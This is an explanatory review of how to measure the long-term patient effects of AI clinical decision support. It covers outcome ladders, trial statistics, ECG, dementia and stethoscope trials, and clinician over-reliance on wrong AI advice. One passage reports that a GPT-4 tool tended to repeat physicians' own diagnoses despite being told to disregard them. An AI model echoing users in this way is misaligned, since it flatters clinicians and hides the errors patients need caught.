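# Assessing the long-term effect of AI clinical decision support on patients when a clinician makes the final decision

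## What AI decision support does in a clinic, and what counts as a patient outcome

AI clinical decision support is software that uses a model trained on data to advise a clinician about a particular patient. The advice may be a risk score, a mark on a scan, a place in a queue or a written comment, and the clinician decides what to do with it. Older decision support mostly applies fixed rules, such as a warning that two drugs interact. *Real-World Effectiveness of AI-Enabled Clinical Decision Support in Primary Care* (Jain, Wu and Wang, 2026) counts a system as AI if its prediction or recommendation depends on a model derived from data, which excludes reminders and fixed risk equations.

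Taj, Osman and colleagues (2026) point out in *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine* that most published studies of medical AI measure accuracy on old records, with no clinician acting on the AI's advice. A physician deciding whether to keep a system needs to know whether patients live longer, have fewer strokes or feel better because their clinician had the advice. This is harder to measure, partly because the effect depends on how the clinician uses the advice and partly because it can take years to appear.

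### Four kinds of system

A risk alert estimates the chance that a patient will soon get worse and notifies staff when the estimate passes a threshold. The protocol *Clinical Effectiveness of AI-Based Cardiac Arrest Prediction System for General Ward Patients* describes a trial of software that predicts cardiac arrest on ordinary hospital wards, so that staff can call in critical care, step up antibiotics or move the patient to intensive care in time.

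An image reader analyses a picture, a video or a tracing such as an electrocardiogram. In one Australian study that Jain and colleagues reviewed, general practices photographed the back of the patient's eye, software checked the photograph for signs of glaucoma, and the general practitioner (GP) received the report during the consultation.

Triage tools change the order in which clinicians see patients or scans. If software detects a probable stroke on a brain scan, it can notify the specialist at once and move the scan up the radiologist's list. The radiologist would have read the scan anyway, so any benefit comes from the minutes saved.

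The newest kind is a language model that comments on a clinician's notes. Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025), in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support*, studied one called AI Consult at Penda Health, a network of primary care clinics in Nairobi. The model reads what the clinician enters in the record and returns suggestions about diagnosis and treatment, with a green signal for no issues, yellow for minor issues or red for critical concerns.

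### The clinician in the loop

"Clinician in the loop" means that a clinician sees the AI's output and decides whether to act on it. Software that acts alone would order an antibiotic or refuse a referral without human review.

The distinction has some legal effect in the United States, where the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) lists four conditions that decision support must meet to fall outside the definition of a device. Two concern the clinician's role. The software must support the clinician's judgement without replacing or directing it, and it must let the clinician independently review the basis of a recommendation, so that he or she does not rely primarily on it. The other two concern the kind of data the software uses, so software that analyses a medical image remains a device even if a radiologist checks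 every output.

An evaluator has to judge the software and the clinician together, because the effect of a recommendation, right or wrong, depends on whether the clinician follows it. Very little of the evidence covers how clinicians respond to the advice. In *AI-Based Clinical Decision Support Systems in Primary Care*, Naye, Ouellet and colleagues (2026) reviewed 11 studies of systems that all aimed to support clinicians rather than replace them. None of the studies reported how often clinicians agreed with the advice, overrode it or relied on it.

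### The ladder of measures

An evaluator can look for an effect at several points between the model and the patient. The table lists these points in order for one system, which reads routine electrocardiograms for signs of low ejection fraction, a condition in which the heart pumps out too little of its blood with each beat.

| Rung | What the evaluator measures | For the electrocardiogram reader |
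|---|---|---|
| Model accuracy | How well the output separates patients with the condition from patients without it | Share of weak hearts that the software flags |
| Clinician decision | Whether the clinician acts on the advice | Heart ultrasounds that clinicians order after a flag |
| Process measure | The care that patients receive | New diagnoses, treatments started |
| Surrogate outcome | An early measure that stands in for a later one | Change in ejection fraction after treatment |
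| Patient-important outcome | Results that patients themselves care about | Deaths, hospital stays for heart failure, quality of life |

The usual summary of accuracy is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC). It is the probability that the model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen patient with the condition than to one without it. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. Sensitivity is the share of patients with the condition whom the software flags, and specificity is the share of patients without it whom the software does not flag.

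Even a published accuracy figure can overstate a system's performance. The glaucoma software had a sensitivity of 65%, but the investigators calculated this only from the 277 of 414 participants whose photographs it could analyse. If glaucoma was equally common among the rest, the software detected about 43% of cases among all participants (277/414 × 65%).

Each step between an AI alert and a patient's outcome can fail for its own reasons. *Effectiveness of Artificial Intelligence Systems in Healthcare* (Ceccarelli, Montagnani and colleagues, 2026) describes a Danish trial in which software monitored emergency calls and recognised 85% of cardiac arrests. Dispatchers who received its alerts often disregarded them. They recognised 93.7% of arrests, compared with 90.5% for dispatchers who received no alerts, a difference that could be due to chance. In an American trial, software found 4.6 times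 as many diagnoses missing from patients' records as standard practice did, but clinicians accepted only 22.1% of the alerts, and later measures of care quality did not significantly improve.

Evaluators take the last step, from better care to better health, for granted more often than any other. Korom and colleagues found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors among clinicians who had AI Consult. This was a real improvement in care, but in a later randomised trial of an almost identical tool, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues found better notes and no significant fall in treatment failures (*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*). Most patients at a primary care clinic recover whether or not the notes are good, so there are few bad outcomes for better care to prevent.

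### Reading the numbers

The trial of the electrocardiogram reader covered 22,641 adults at 45 primary care sites. Clinicians newly diagnosed low ejection fraction in 2.1% of patients with the software and 1.6% without it. The absolute difference is 0.5 percentage points, or one more diagnosis for every 200 patients. The relative risk is 2.1 / 1.6 = 1.31, or 31% more diagnoses. Both figures are correct, but a department needs the absolute difference to estimate how many more diagnoses it would make with the software.

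Many trials report an odds ratio instead. The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it does not happen:

- with the software: 0.021 / 0.979 = 0.0215
- without it: 0.016 / 0.984 = 0.0163
- odds ratio: 0.0215 / 0.0163 = 1.32

When an event is rare, as here, the odds ratio and the relative risk are nearly equal, but when it is common they can differ widely. In a Norwegian trial of decision support for physiotherapists, 59.7% of patients in the AI group had a clinically important improvement in function, against 70.3% under usual care. These percentages give a relative risk of 0.85 and an odds ratio of 0.63. The trial's published odds ratio, after statistical adjustment, was 0.41. A reader who mistook that for a relative risk would think patients in the AI group were 59% less likely to improve, but by the unadjusted percentages they were about 15% less likely.

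A hazard ratio compares how fast events happen. At each moment it includes only the patients who have not yet had the event, so it suits long studies that people leave at different times. Jain and colleagues cite a trial of prompts to offer medication that prevents HIV infection. The hazard ratio was 1.32, meaning that at any given time, patients whose clinicians received the prompts were starting this care at a rate about a third higher. A single hazard ratio averages over the whole follow-up, so an early harm and a later benefit can cancel out.

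That trial's 95% confidence interval (CI) ran from 0.84 to 2.10. The data were therefore compatible with a modest decrease and with a doubling, and the investigators could not claim an effect. A trial of AI reports for childhood asthma shows where such width comes from. Asthma attacks occurred in 12% of the 90 children whose clinicians received the reports and in 15% of the 94 others. The standard error of the difference, which is the typical size of the chance variation in it, is

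√(0.12 × 0.88 / 90 + 0.15 × 0.85 / 94) ≈ 0.050, or 5 percentage points.

The approximate 95% confidence interval (1.96 standard errors in each direction) runs from 13 points fewer attacks to 7 points more. A trial would need roughly 2,000 children in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of 3 points, so a finding of "no significant difference" among 184 children leaves the question open.

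A non-inferiority trial tests whether a new arrangement, perhaps a cheaper one, is not meaningfully worse than the old one. The investigators set a margin in advance, the largest loss they would accept, and the new arrangement passes if the whole confidence interval for the difference lies on the acceptable side of that margin. Ceccarelli and colleagues describe a trial with 368 participants that compared an AI lifestyle coach with human coaches for diabetes prevention. That software dealt with patients directly, but the arithmetic is the same. The combined goal was reached by 31.7% of the AI group and 31.9% of the human group. If the groups were of equal size, the interval runs from about 10 points worse to 9 points better, so the software would just pass with a margin of 10 points and fail with a margin of 5, despite the nearly identical percentages. An ordinary trial that finds no difference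 has not passed such a test, and Agweyu and colleagues warn that finding no difference in harms in their trial does not prove equal safety.

### What the 2026 reviews found

Jain and colleagues looked for studies published from 2011 through 2025 in which primary care clinicians used decision support on real patients. Of the 24 that qualified, 14 tested fixed rules or equations and 10 tested AI. Six of the 10 were randomised trials, and only two, the asthma trial and the physiotherapy trial, measured patient-important outcomes. Neither showed a benefit. In the physiotherapy trial of 724 patients, 55.4% of the AI group and 54.8% of the usual care group felt better overall after 12 weeks. The difference in function described above favoured usual care.

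That last result is weak evidence of harm. The gap was smaller than the 15% the investigators had set beforehand as clinically important. Naye and colleagues list 12 patient-level results from the same trial. Ten showed no difference and two favoured usual care. With 12 independent comparisons at the usual 5% threshold, chance alone would produce at least one false difference about 46% of the time. These outcomes overlap, so the true figure is probably lower. The physiotherapists also made little use of the tool, mainly to confirm what they already meant to do. The trial is therefore informative about what happened when a clinic installed the system, but much less so about what the advice would do if clinicians followed it.

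Naye and colleagues, whose review appeared in the same month, also found more consistent gains in workflow than in patients' health. The two teams disagreed about how far to trust the three trials that appear in both reviews, which include the asthma and physiotherapy trials. Naye and colleagues rated all three at high risk of bias, while Jain and colleagues had only "some concerns" about them.

The evidence from hospitals is a little better. Taj and colleagues found nine studies of systems in live use in internal medicine. Care processes improved consistently, and four studies reported fewer deaths, but three of those four were not randomised. *Real-World Implementation and Evaluation of AI-Driven Clinical Decision Support in Emergency Medicine* (Saleem, Zare Bidoki and colleagues, 2026) includes 20 studies whose evaluation methods could be assessed. Eight of them tested their systems live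 or prospectively, and few of those eight systematically measured long-term patient outcomes.

Ceccarelli and colleagues report that 40 of 54 randomised trials across healthcare were positive. This conflicts less with the evidence above than it seems to, because they judged each trial mainly by its own primary endpoint, whatever that measured. A colonoscopy trial counted as positive because image-reading software raised the adenoma detection rate from 40.4% to 54.8%, but it did not measure cancer deaths. The largest group of trials also tested chatbots and apps that deal with patients directly, with no clinician making the decisions. There are exceptions, notably a study of 6,848 emergency patients with pneumonia in which decision support was associated with 38% lower odds of death within 30 days. But the median follow-up across the 54 trials was about 12 weeks.

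### Why the effects can take years

Twelve weeks of follow-up may be enough for pneumonia but is far too short for cancer screening, because cancer usually develops slowly. The 2026 review *Will AI Replace Physicians in the Near Future?* cites a large mammography programme in which AI-assisted reading raised cancer detection by 17.6%. Researchers are still following screened women to find out whether fewer die as a result, which depends on tumours that would otherwise have been found years later.

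Some of those additional cancers may be overdiagnosed, meaning that they would never have caused symptoms. A woman with such a tumour has surgery and years of check-ups for no benefit, but at diagnosis nobody can tell her case from one in which early treatment will save a life. If the software only brings diagnoses forward, later screening rounds should find correspondingly fewer cancers. If the total number of cancers found stays higher for many years, overdiagnosis is the likely reason.

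Clinicians also change over time. They may learn when to trust a system, grow tired of its alerts, or lose some of their unaided skill (deskilling). A three-month trial would detect little of this.

Finally, both the data and the software change over time. Saleem and colleagues cite a system for COVID-19 admissions whose two AUROCs fell from 0.91 to 0.85 and from 0.89 to 0.80 in prospective use. Only three of the 20 studies in their technical review described any plan for updating or maintaining the model. The AI Consult trial used the May 2025 release of GPT-4o, and Agweyu and colleagues describe their result as a benchmark for its time, since newer versions will probably perform differently. By the time a hospital has five-year outcomes, the patients in the study may have received advice from several models.

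## Tracing the steps from a piece of advice to a patient's outcome

Before collecting any data, an evaluator can list everything that must happen for a piece of advice to help a patient, and put a number on each step. A system that looks for undiagnosed disease has six:

1. The patient has the condition.
2. The system flags it.
3. The clinician sees the flag.
4. The clinician acts, usually by ordering a test that confirms the diagnosis.
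5. The patient takes up treatment.
6. The treatment works.

The expected benefit is the product of the steps:

benefit = number of patients × P(condition) × P(flag) × P(seen) × P(action) × P(treatment) × reduction in risk

Each probability applies only to patients who have passed all the earlier steps. P(treatment), for instance, is the share of newly diagnosed patients who take the drug. Because the probabilities multiply, if each of the four steps from flag to treatment succeeds 80% of the time, only 41% of patients with the condition reach treatment (0.8⁴). Some of those patients would have reached it without the software, so the evaluator must subtract the share who would be treated under usual care.

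### The electrocardiogram trial

The trial of the AI electrocardiogram reader measured the middle steps between advice and outcome unusually well. Yao, Rushlow and colleagues (2021), in *Artificial intelligence-enabled electrocardiograms for identification of patients with low ejection fraction*, randomly assigned 120 primary care teams either to see the software's results or to give usual care. A positive result triggered an email suggesting a heart ultrasound (echocardiogram). *Provider Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence–Guided Screening for Low Ejection Fraction* (Barry, Zhu and colleagues, 2022) reports that further emails followed if the clinician neither ordered the scan nor gave a reason for declining it.

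The investigators also ran the software on the usual care patients' electrocardiograms but did not show the clinicians the results. This let them compare flagged patients whose clinicians knew about the flag with those whose clinicians did not. The table converts the published percentages to counts per 10,000 patients.

| Per 10,000 patients | AI results shown | Usual care | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
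| Patients with a positive AI result | 600 | 600 | 0 |
| Of these, patients who had an echocardiogram | 298 | 229 | 69 |
| Of these 600, patients with a new diagnosis | 117 | 87 | 30 |
| All patients with a new diagnosis | 210 | 160 | 50 |

Among flagged patients, clinicians made about 39 diagnoses per 100 scans with the AI results and 38 without them. The gain in this group therefore came from scanning more people, with no improvement in choosing whom to scan.

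Only 30 of the 50 extra diagnoses were in patients the software had flagged. The other 20 or so were in unflagged patients, for whom no email went out. Chance could explain these, or clinicians in the AI group may have become more watchful for the condition in general.

### From diagnoses to deaths

The trial's main outcome was new diagnoses within 90 days, so an estimate of deaths avoided has to borrow the later steps. Suppose that 70% of the extra patients take treatment and that treatment cuts their five-year risk of death from 25% to 20%. Both figures are assumptions chosen for illustration. Then, per 10,000 patients:

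50 extra diagnoses × 0.70 × 0.05 = 1.75 deaths avoided over five years

That is one death avoided for about every 5,700 patients whose electrocardiogram the software reads. The next table changes one step at a time.

| Assumption | Extra diagnoses | Share treated | Fall in risk of death | Deaths avoided per 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base case | 50 | 70% | 5 points | 1.75 |
| Every diagnosed patient takes treatment | 50 | 100% | 5 points | 2.5 |
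| Only half take treatment | 50 | 50% | 5 points | 1.25 |
| Treatment works half as well | 50 | 70% | 2.5 points | 0.9 |
| Only patients with an ejection fraction of 40% or less benefit | 30 | 70% | 5 points | 1.05 |
| Clinicians scan every flagged patient | 167 | 70% | 5 points | 5.8 |

The clinician's decision to scan limits the benefit most. The emails raised scanning among flagged patients from 38.1% to 49.6%, which closed less than a fifth of the gap to 100%. Treatment uptake is already 70%, so raising it to 100% would be a relative increase of only 43% and would avoid less than one additional death.

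The figure of 5.8 is optimistic because it assumes that the remaining flagged patients would have low ejection fraction as often as the patients clinicians chose to scan. If they had it half as often, the result would be about 3.8, still more than perfect treatment could achieve. A department with this system would do better to find out why clinicians decline the scan than to fund a programme to help patients keep taking their tablets.

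The uncertainty is large even before the assumed steps are included. The confidence interval for the odds ratio was 1.01 to 1.61, which corresponds to 2 to 95 extra diagnoses per 10,000 patients. With the later steps held at their base values, the number of deaths avoided ranges from nearly zero to 3.3.

### What later studies add about treatment and outcomes

*Cost-Effectiveness of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Electrocardiograms for Early Detection of Low Ejection Fraction* (Thao, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) follows patients in the same trial one step further, to their prescriptions. It reports that 95.3% of diagnosed patients were prescribed at least one relevant drug, with 91.3% prescribed a beta-blocker and 79.1% an ACE inhibitor or angiotensin receptor blocker. This makes 70% look cautious, but a prescription does not show that the patient took the drug. Doctors also prescribe these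 drugs for high blood pressure, so some patients may have been taking them already.

Thao and colleagues also counted patients with an ejection fraction of 40% or less, for whom treatment guidelines are firmer. Clinicians found an ejection fraction this low in 0.9% of the AI group and 0.6% of the usual care group, which is roughly 30 extra patients per 10,000. The rest of the 50 extra patients had milder weakness, for which the benefit of treatment is less clear.

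For the last step, the investigators relied on older drug trials, including two of enalapril from 1991 and 1992. Their model projects an average gain of 0.0139 quality-adjusted life years (QALYs) per person, where one QALY is a year in full health. That is about five days each, though in practice a few patients would gain much more and most would gain nothing. The model assumes that every diagnosed patient gets treatment. When the investigators assumed that only half did, the cost per QALY fell from $27,858 to $23,328, presumably because spending on care fell along with the benefit. A manager who looked only at cost per QALY would therefore miss a failure as serious as half of diagnosed patients going untreated. Mayo Clinic and several of the investigators have a financial interest because they have licensed AI electrocardiogram software to a company.

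A second large trial, *Artificial intelligence-assisted diagnosis and prognostication in low ejection fraction using electrocardiograms* (Tsai, Lin and colleagues, 2025), did record deaths. It randomised 13,631 hospital inpatients in Taiwan whose doctors were not cardiologists. Within 30 days, 1.5% of patients in the AI group were newly diagnosed with low ejection fraction, compared with 1.1% in the group without it. Over the same period, 4.3% of patients died with the AI and 4.5% without (hazard ratio 1.00, 95% CI 0.84 to 1.17).

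The small number of extra diagnoses means the trial could not have detected any realistic effect on deaths within 30 days. The AI group had about 27 more diagnoses than usual care would have produced. If all 27 patients would otherwise have died within 30 days and treatment had saved every one, mortality would have fallen from 4.5% to about 4.1%. That is a ratio of 0.91, which still lies inside the interval for the mortality result.

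The extra diagnoses also arose differently in Taiwan, where clinicians who saw the alert scanned slightly fewer of their flagged patients (37% against 43%), but 34.2% of those scans showed low ejection fraction, compared with 20.2% under usual care. Cardiology consultations for flagged patients rose from 23.5% to 29.3%, so specialists may have helped to choose whom to scan. Tsai and colleagues noticed this only after seeing the data and call the analysis hypothesis-generating. The explanation would be more convincing if they had specified the consultation step in advance. They had also registered a different plan, with 84,000 patients, 90 days of follow-up and a stricter definition of low ejection fraction, and updated the registry more than a year after the last patients entered.

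*Artificial Intelligence‐Enabled Electrocardiogram Screening for Detection of Low Ejection Fraction* (Ahmed, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) pooled these two trials with a smaller one among pregnant and postpartum women in Nigeria. The relative risk of a new diagnosis was 1.36 (95% CI 1.12 to 1.64), or one extra diagnosis for every 204 patients screened, which is very close to the 50 per 10,000 used above. The trials reported treatment too inconsistently for those results to be pooled. When the reviewers repeated their search in September 2026, two further trials had not yet reported results.

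Their paper rates the certainty of the main finding as high in the text but low in the summary table. It also reports that about 19.5% of the flagged patients who were scanned in the American trial had low ejection fraction. The correct figure is about 39%, because 19.5% is the share of all flagged patients who received a diagnosis, and only half of the flagged patients had a scan. An evaluator who used 19.5% as the yield per scan in the chain would halve the estimated benefit.

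None of the three pooled trials has shown that patients live longer or stay out of hospital because software helped find a low ejection fraction. The recent review *Artificial intelligence–enabled electrocardiography for assessment of left ventricular systolic dysfunction* notes that neither of the two large trials was designed to show this.

### Chains that break earlier

In the dementia trial, the clinician's response was the step that failed. Boustani, Ben Miled and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Detection of Dementia in Primary Care*, tested a "passive digital marker", a model that searches existing health records for signs of early dementia. They randomly assigned nine Indianapolis clinics to three arrangements, three clinics to each, and followed 5,325 patients aged about 65 and over for a year. The message to the clinician recommended referral to a memory clinic.

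| | Usual care | Marker alone | Marker plus patient questionnaire |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients who had a diagnostic work-up | 29.0% | 27.8% | 36.7% |
| Patients with a new diagnosis | 12.4% | 10.3% | 15.4% |

The marker alone led to no more work-ups than usual care, so it was unlikely to have led to more diagnoses. When the questionnaire was added, work-ups and diagnoses both rose, and the adjusted odds ratio for diagnosis was 1.31 (95% CI 1.05 to 1.64).

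Patients' answers to the questionnaire are unlikely to explain most of the combined group's gain. Only 476 of its 2,301 patients (20.7%) completed the questionnaire. Of these, 65 (13.7%) received a diagnosis, compared with 290 (15.9%) of the 1,825 who did not complete it. The invitation may have led patients to mention their memory to the doctor, or staff may have paid more attention to the alerts. The group's three clinics may also diagnose more dementia than the others. Boustani and colleagues found that differences between clinics explained less than 1% of the variation, but three clinics per group are too few to judge this well.

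The investigators set out the steps they expected beforehand, which makes the result easier to interpret. *Digital detection of dementia (D3)*, the protocol, predicts a rise in both work-ups and diagnoses. The trial team expected the combined approach to raise diagnoses from 6% to 13%. Usual care alone produced 12.4%, so there was much less easy-to-find undiagnosed disease than they had assumed.

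A British trial failed at an even earlier step, because clinicians seldom used the device. *Triple cardiovascular disease detection with an artificial intelligence-enabled stethoscope (TRICORDER)* (Kelshiker, Bächtiger and colleagues, 2026) compared 96 general practices that were given AI stethoscopes with 109 others. Heart failure diagnoses did not increase (rate ratio 0.94, 95% CI 0.86 to 1.02). The practices with stethoscopes had about 702,000 registered patients and recorded 12,725 examinations, so clinicians examined at most 1.8% of these patients with the device. *AI-enabled stethoscopes show promise for improving diagnosis of cardiovascular conditions* (Medcalf) reports that use declined in some practices because the device added steps to the consultation and connected poorly with the record system.

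Patients examined with the stethoscope had nearly twice as many new heart failure diagnoses as other patients. This is weak evidence of the device's effect, because doctors listen to the hearts of people they already suspect of having heart disease. A finding from the electrocardiogram trial has the same problem. Mayo Clinic reported that clinicians who readily adopted the tool diagnosed low ejection fraction at twice the rate of those who did not, but the ready adopters may also be more thorough doctors.

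### The chain of harms

The same alert also starts a second chain of steps that can lead to harm, including for patients who do not have the condition. Jain and colleagues found that studies in primary care rarely planned to measure harms such as false alarms, overdiagnosis or the burden of alerts, and rarely counted them. An evaluator can estimate most of these harms in the same units as the benefit.

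**False alarms.** These depend on the threshold at which the software raises a flag. *Translational maturity of artificial intelligence-enabled electrocardiography varies across cardiovascular diseases* cites one model with a sensitivity of 26.9% and a specificity of 97.4%. The software in Taiwan had 72.4% and 89.1%. Suppose that 200 of 10,000 patients have an undiagnosed weak heart. The cautious setting would find 54 of them and raise 255 false alarms, while the sensitive one would find 145 and raise 1,068. Each additional true case costs about nine additional false alarms. (The two models define low ejection fraction differently, so the comparison only illustrates the trade-off.)

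**Needless tests.** In the American trial, the 69 extra scans among flagged patients produced 30 extra diagnoses, so 39 found no low ejection fraction. This is a modest burden by the standards of screening. An echocardiogram is painless, but Thao and colleagues put its cost at $1,801, and some patients will worry while they wait for it.

**Treatment without benefit.** In the base case, 35 extra patients per 10,000 take treatment. Over five years, about 26 of them would have survived without it, 7 die despite it and 1.75 survive because of it. Some of the 26 may avoid heart failure, but others may be overdiagnosed and take daily tablets that don't help them and may cause side effects. Ahmed and colleagues accept that the trials cannot rule this out. The trials also cannot rule out lead-time bias, in which patients seem to survive longer after diagnosis only because they were diagnosed sooner.

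**Attention taken from other patients.** If a clinician spends three minutes on each flag, 600 flags take 30 hours. If the ultrasound clinic is already full, each extra scan also delays another patient's. Such effects could cancel the benefit. If the risk of death among the 9,400 unflagged patients rose by one in 5,400, the extra deaths would offset the 1.75 deaths avoided. No trial of practical size could detect that rise directly, but the evaluator can track its likely causes, such as how long unflagged patients wait for a scan.

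The absence of a flag can also harm patients, if a clinician takes it as proof that the heart is healthy and skips a scan they would otherwise have ordered. This does not seem to have happened in the American trial, where clinicians scanned 17.3% of unflagged patients in the AI group and 17.0% under usual care.

### A 2026 framework for recording the steps

Several of these calculations are possible only because the investigators recorded who received a flag and what the clinician did next. Kirchhoff, Berns and colleagues (2026), in *A testable framework linking diagnostic AI contribution to outcome measurement*, propose a minimum set of records for any hospital that uses such a system. For each patient the hospital would log:

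- whether the patient was eligible for the advice
- whether the system was working at the time
- whether the advice appeared on screen, when and to whom
- what the clinician did, including any override and the reason for it
- the period over which to count outcomes
- the version of the software, and other facts that could affect the result, such as staffing and how ill the patient was

Separating "working" from "appeared on screen" is useful because a hospital that counts every patient on a ward with the software installed will overstate how many had its help. Kirchhoff and colleagues also ask hospitals to set an "alert budget" before launch, meaning the number of alerts per clinician per shift they will tolerate, and to agree in advance who can switch the system off. For software that reorders a radiologist's list, they recommend measuring what happens to the scans it did not flag.

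A hospital decides which outcomes to measure by scoring its system from 1 to 5 on the complexity of the data, the severity of the disease, the difficulty of the clinical question and the degree of AI involvement. A score of 4 or more makes certain measures compulsory. An alert for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, scores 5 for severity, so the hospital would have to track safety and patients' clinical outcomes.

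This scoring is the weaker part of the proposal. Kirchhoff and colleagues present no patient data and say that the cut-off of 4 is only a starting convention. Nobody has yet shown that different raters would give the same system the same score, or that the scores work better than asking how severe the disease is. Two of the researchers work for a company that sells diagnostic decision support, a conflict of interest they discuss openly.

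The framework's list of records has no separate entry for whether the patient took the treatment, so a department would have to add pharmacy data or ask patients. The framework also gives no method for multiplying the steps together to estimate the expected benefit. Even with a complete log, a department could not tell what clinicians would have done without the advice. In the electrocardiogram trial, clinicians without the advice scanned 38.1% of the flagged patients.

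## Setting the clinician's role and measuring how the advice is used

An evaluator can find out what clinicians would have done without the advice by withholding it for some patients, or by asking clinicians for their own judgement before they see it. Asking works only if the system doesn't show its advice until they have answered. The timing and form of the advice also affect how often clinicians follow it when it is right and when it is wrong, and an evaluator has to measure these two rates separately.

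### Four cases and a formula

Each time a clinician receives advice, one of four things happens:

| | Clinician follows the advice | Clinician does not follow it |
|---|---|---|
| AI is right | Correct decision | Wrong override: the patient loses the benefit |
| AI is wrong | Over-reliance: the patient may come to harm | Correct override, if the clinician's own choice is right |

The share of final decisions that are correct is

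final accuracy = a·r + (1 − a)·s

where a is the AI's accuracy, r is the clinician's accuracy when the AI is right, and s is the clinician's accuracy when the AI is wrong. For a yes-or-no decision, s is simply the share of wrong advice that the clinician overrides. With more options it can be lower, because a clinician may reject one wrong diagnosis and settle on another.

Take a = 0.86, r = 0.95 and s = 0.30:

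0.86 × 0.95 + 0.14 × 0.30 = 0.817 + 0.042 = 0.859

The clinician adds nothing to the average here, since following the software every time would give 0.86. But 0.859 may still be much better than the clinician would do alone. Suppose that unaided clinicians are right in 75% of the cases the AI gets right and in 60% of those it gets wrong. For 1,000 patients:

| | Patients | Correct without advice | Correct with advice | Change |
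|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI is right | 860 | 645 | 817 | +172 |
| AI is wrong | 140 | 84 | 42 | −42 |
| All | 1,000 | 729 | 859 | +130 |

Accuracy rises by 13 percentage points, but where the AI is wrong, clinicians make 42 more errors than they would have made alone. A trial that reported only the gain in accuracy would look like a clear success. The advice is beneficial overall if all errors are equally serious, but harmful if each new error does more than about four times as much harm as each error avoided (172 avoided/42 new). That could happen if the software mostly helps doctors tell one harmless rash from another but occasionally leads them to dismiss a suspected melanoma.

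### The dermatology experiment

*Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) reports enough detail to fill in this table with real decisions. The experiment tested CORA, a language model that looks up dermatology textbooks and guidelines and cites passages to support its answer. Forty-six physicians from 21 countries each answered 16 written multiple-choice questions, which gave 736 pairs of decisions. For each question, physicians first answered alone, then saw CORA's answer with the cited passages, judged whether each passage supported that answer, and kept or changed their original choice.

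Some of CORA's answers were wrong. The investigators had not planted these mistakes, and the invitation did not warn physicians about them. Nobody told the physicians afterwards whether an answer was right.

Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. Thirty-seven physicians improved, eight stayed the same and one got worse. With CORA's help physicians corrected 110 wrong answers, and they abandoned 23 right ones. The published counts also allow a split by whether CORA was right:

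| | Decisions | Correct before seeing CORA | Correct after |
|---|---|---|---|
| CORA right | 644 | 473 (73%) | 577 (90%) |
| CORA wrong | 92 | 48 (52%) | 31 (34%) |
| All | 736 | 521 (71%) | 608 (83%) |

In the formula's terms, a = 0.875, r = 0.90 and s = 0.34. Physicians would have scored higher, 87.5%, if they had copied CORA every time. In the 44 decisions where both CORA and the physician were wrong at first, no physician then found the right answer.

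When CORA contradicted a physician who was right, the physician kept the right answer 64.6% of the time (95% CI 51.0% to 78.4%). The citations seem to have mattered a great deal. Physicians kept their right answer in 23 of 25 such decisions when they found no passage supporting CORA's wrong answer, but in only 8 of 23 when they thought a passage supported it. Physicians who had been wrong also adopted CORA's right answer more often when they saw support for it in the citations (76.9% of the time) than when they did not (34.0%).

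The citation result is the weaker part of the evidence because it rests on 48 decisions and physicians rated the passages after seeing CORA's answer. Those already inclined to agree with the answer may have read the passages more generously. Investigators would have to vary the citations at random to find out whether they cause over-reliance. No group answered twice without CORA, so part of the overall gain may come from taking a second look. The study also used exam questions, chosen from those for which CORA had found enough material to answer.

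*Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reviews further evidence that wrong AI advice can mislead clinicians. In a mammography experiment, readers' accuracy fell sharply when the AI's suggestions were incorrect, and in a trial, wrong advice misled even physicians trained in AI. Sánchez treats these findings as tentative because they come from single studies or simulated reading.

### Before or after the clinician's own judgement

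A clinician who sees the advice first may anchor on it, shifting their own estimate towards it. Showing the advice second should protect against this. Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026), in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, compared the two orders among 70 American physicians working through written cases with a customised version of GPT-4. One group read the AI's analysis before giving their own. The other answered first, using ordinary references, then saw the AI's analysis and could revise.

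| | Mean score |
|---|---|
| Physicians with ordinary references | 75% |
| AI after the physician's judgement | 82% |
| AI before the physician's judgement | 85% |
| AI alone | 87% |

Physicians shown the AI first scored 3.0 points higher than those shown it second (95% CI −1.7 to 7.6). On the final diagnosis and next steps, which matter most to a patient, they scored 8.9 points higher (95% CI 1.1 to 16). The trial therefore gives no sign that asking physicians to commit themselves first leads to better decisions, at least with an AI as accurate as this one. But it was small and designed to detect a difference of 10 points, and Everett and colleagues call it exploratory.

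The physicians who answered before seeing the AI's advice also supplied the 75% baseline, so their scores before and after the advice can be compared. Their scores on diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases and fell in 12. The AI-first group doesn't allow this comparison because those physicians gave no answers before seeing the advice.

Asking the physician first created another problem. Physicians pasted their answers into the system along with the case, and the model tended to repeat them, although the investigators had told it to disregard them. In a sample of 58 cases, the AI's list included all three of the physician's initial diagnoses 48% of the time in this group, compared with 3% in the AI-first group. An AI that repeats the physician's diagnoses is less likely to catch an error in them. A hospital can avoid this by having the software generate its advice before it receives the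 clinician's judgement, and show that advice afterwards.

Some doctors already prefer to think through a case before consulting AI. Trainee general practitioners in Germany, interviewed for *Artificial intelligence and clinical reasoning*, typically formed their own list of diagnoses and then used a language model to check it. One said, "I let myself be inspired, but I don't let myself be persuaded." The dermatology experiment suggests that resisting persuasion is difficult.

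### One recommendation, several options or an explanation

Designers sometimes hope that vaguer advice will make clinicians think harder. *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 228 critical care physicians in the United States, who chose fluids and blood pressure drugs for up to six difficult written cases of sepsis. The investigators randomly assigned each physician to see a single recommended treatment, two or three options to consider, or one to three options to avoid. Each physician received no advice on one randomly chosen case. Five experts had rated every possible treatment beforehand.

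| Advice | Optimal decisions | Expected if physicians had always followed the advice |
|---|---|---|
| None | 47.1% | – |
| One recommended treatment | 56.3% | 31.8% |
| Options to consider | 47.9% | 31.2% |
| Options to avoid | 42.9% | 43.2% |

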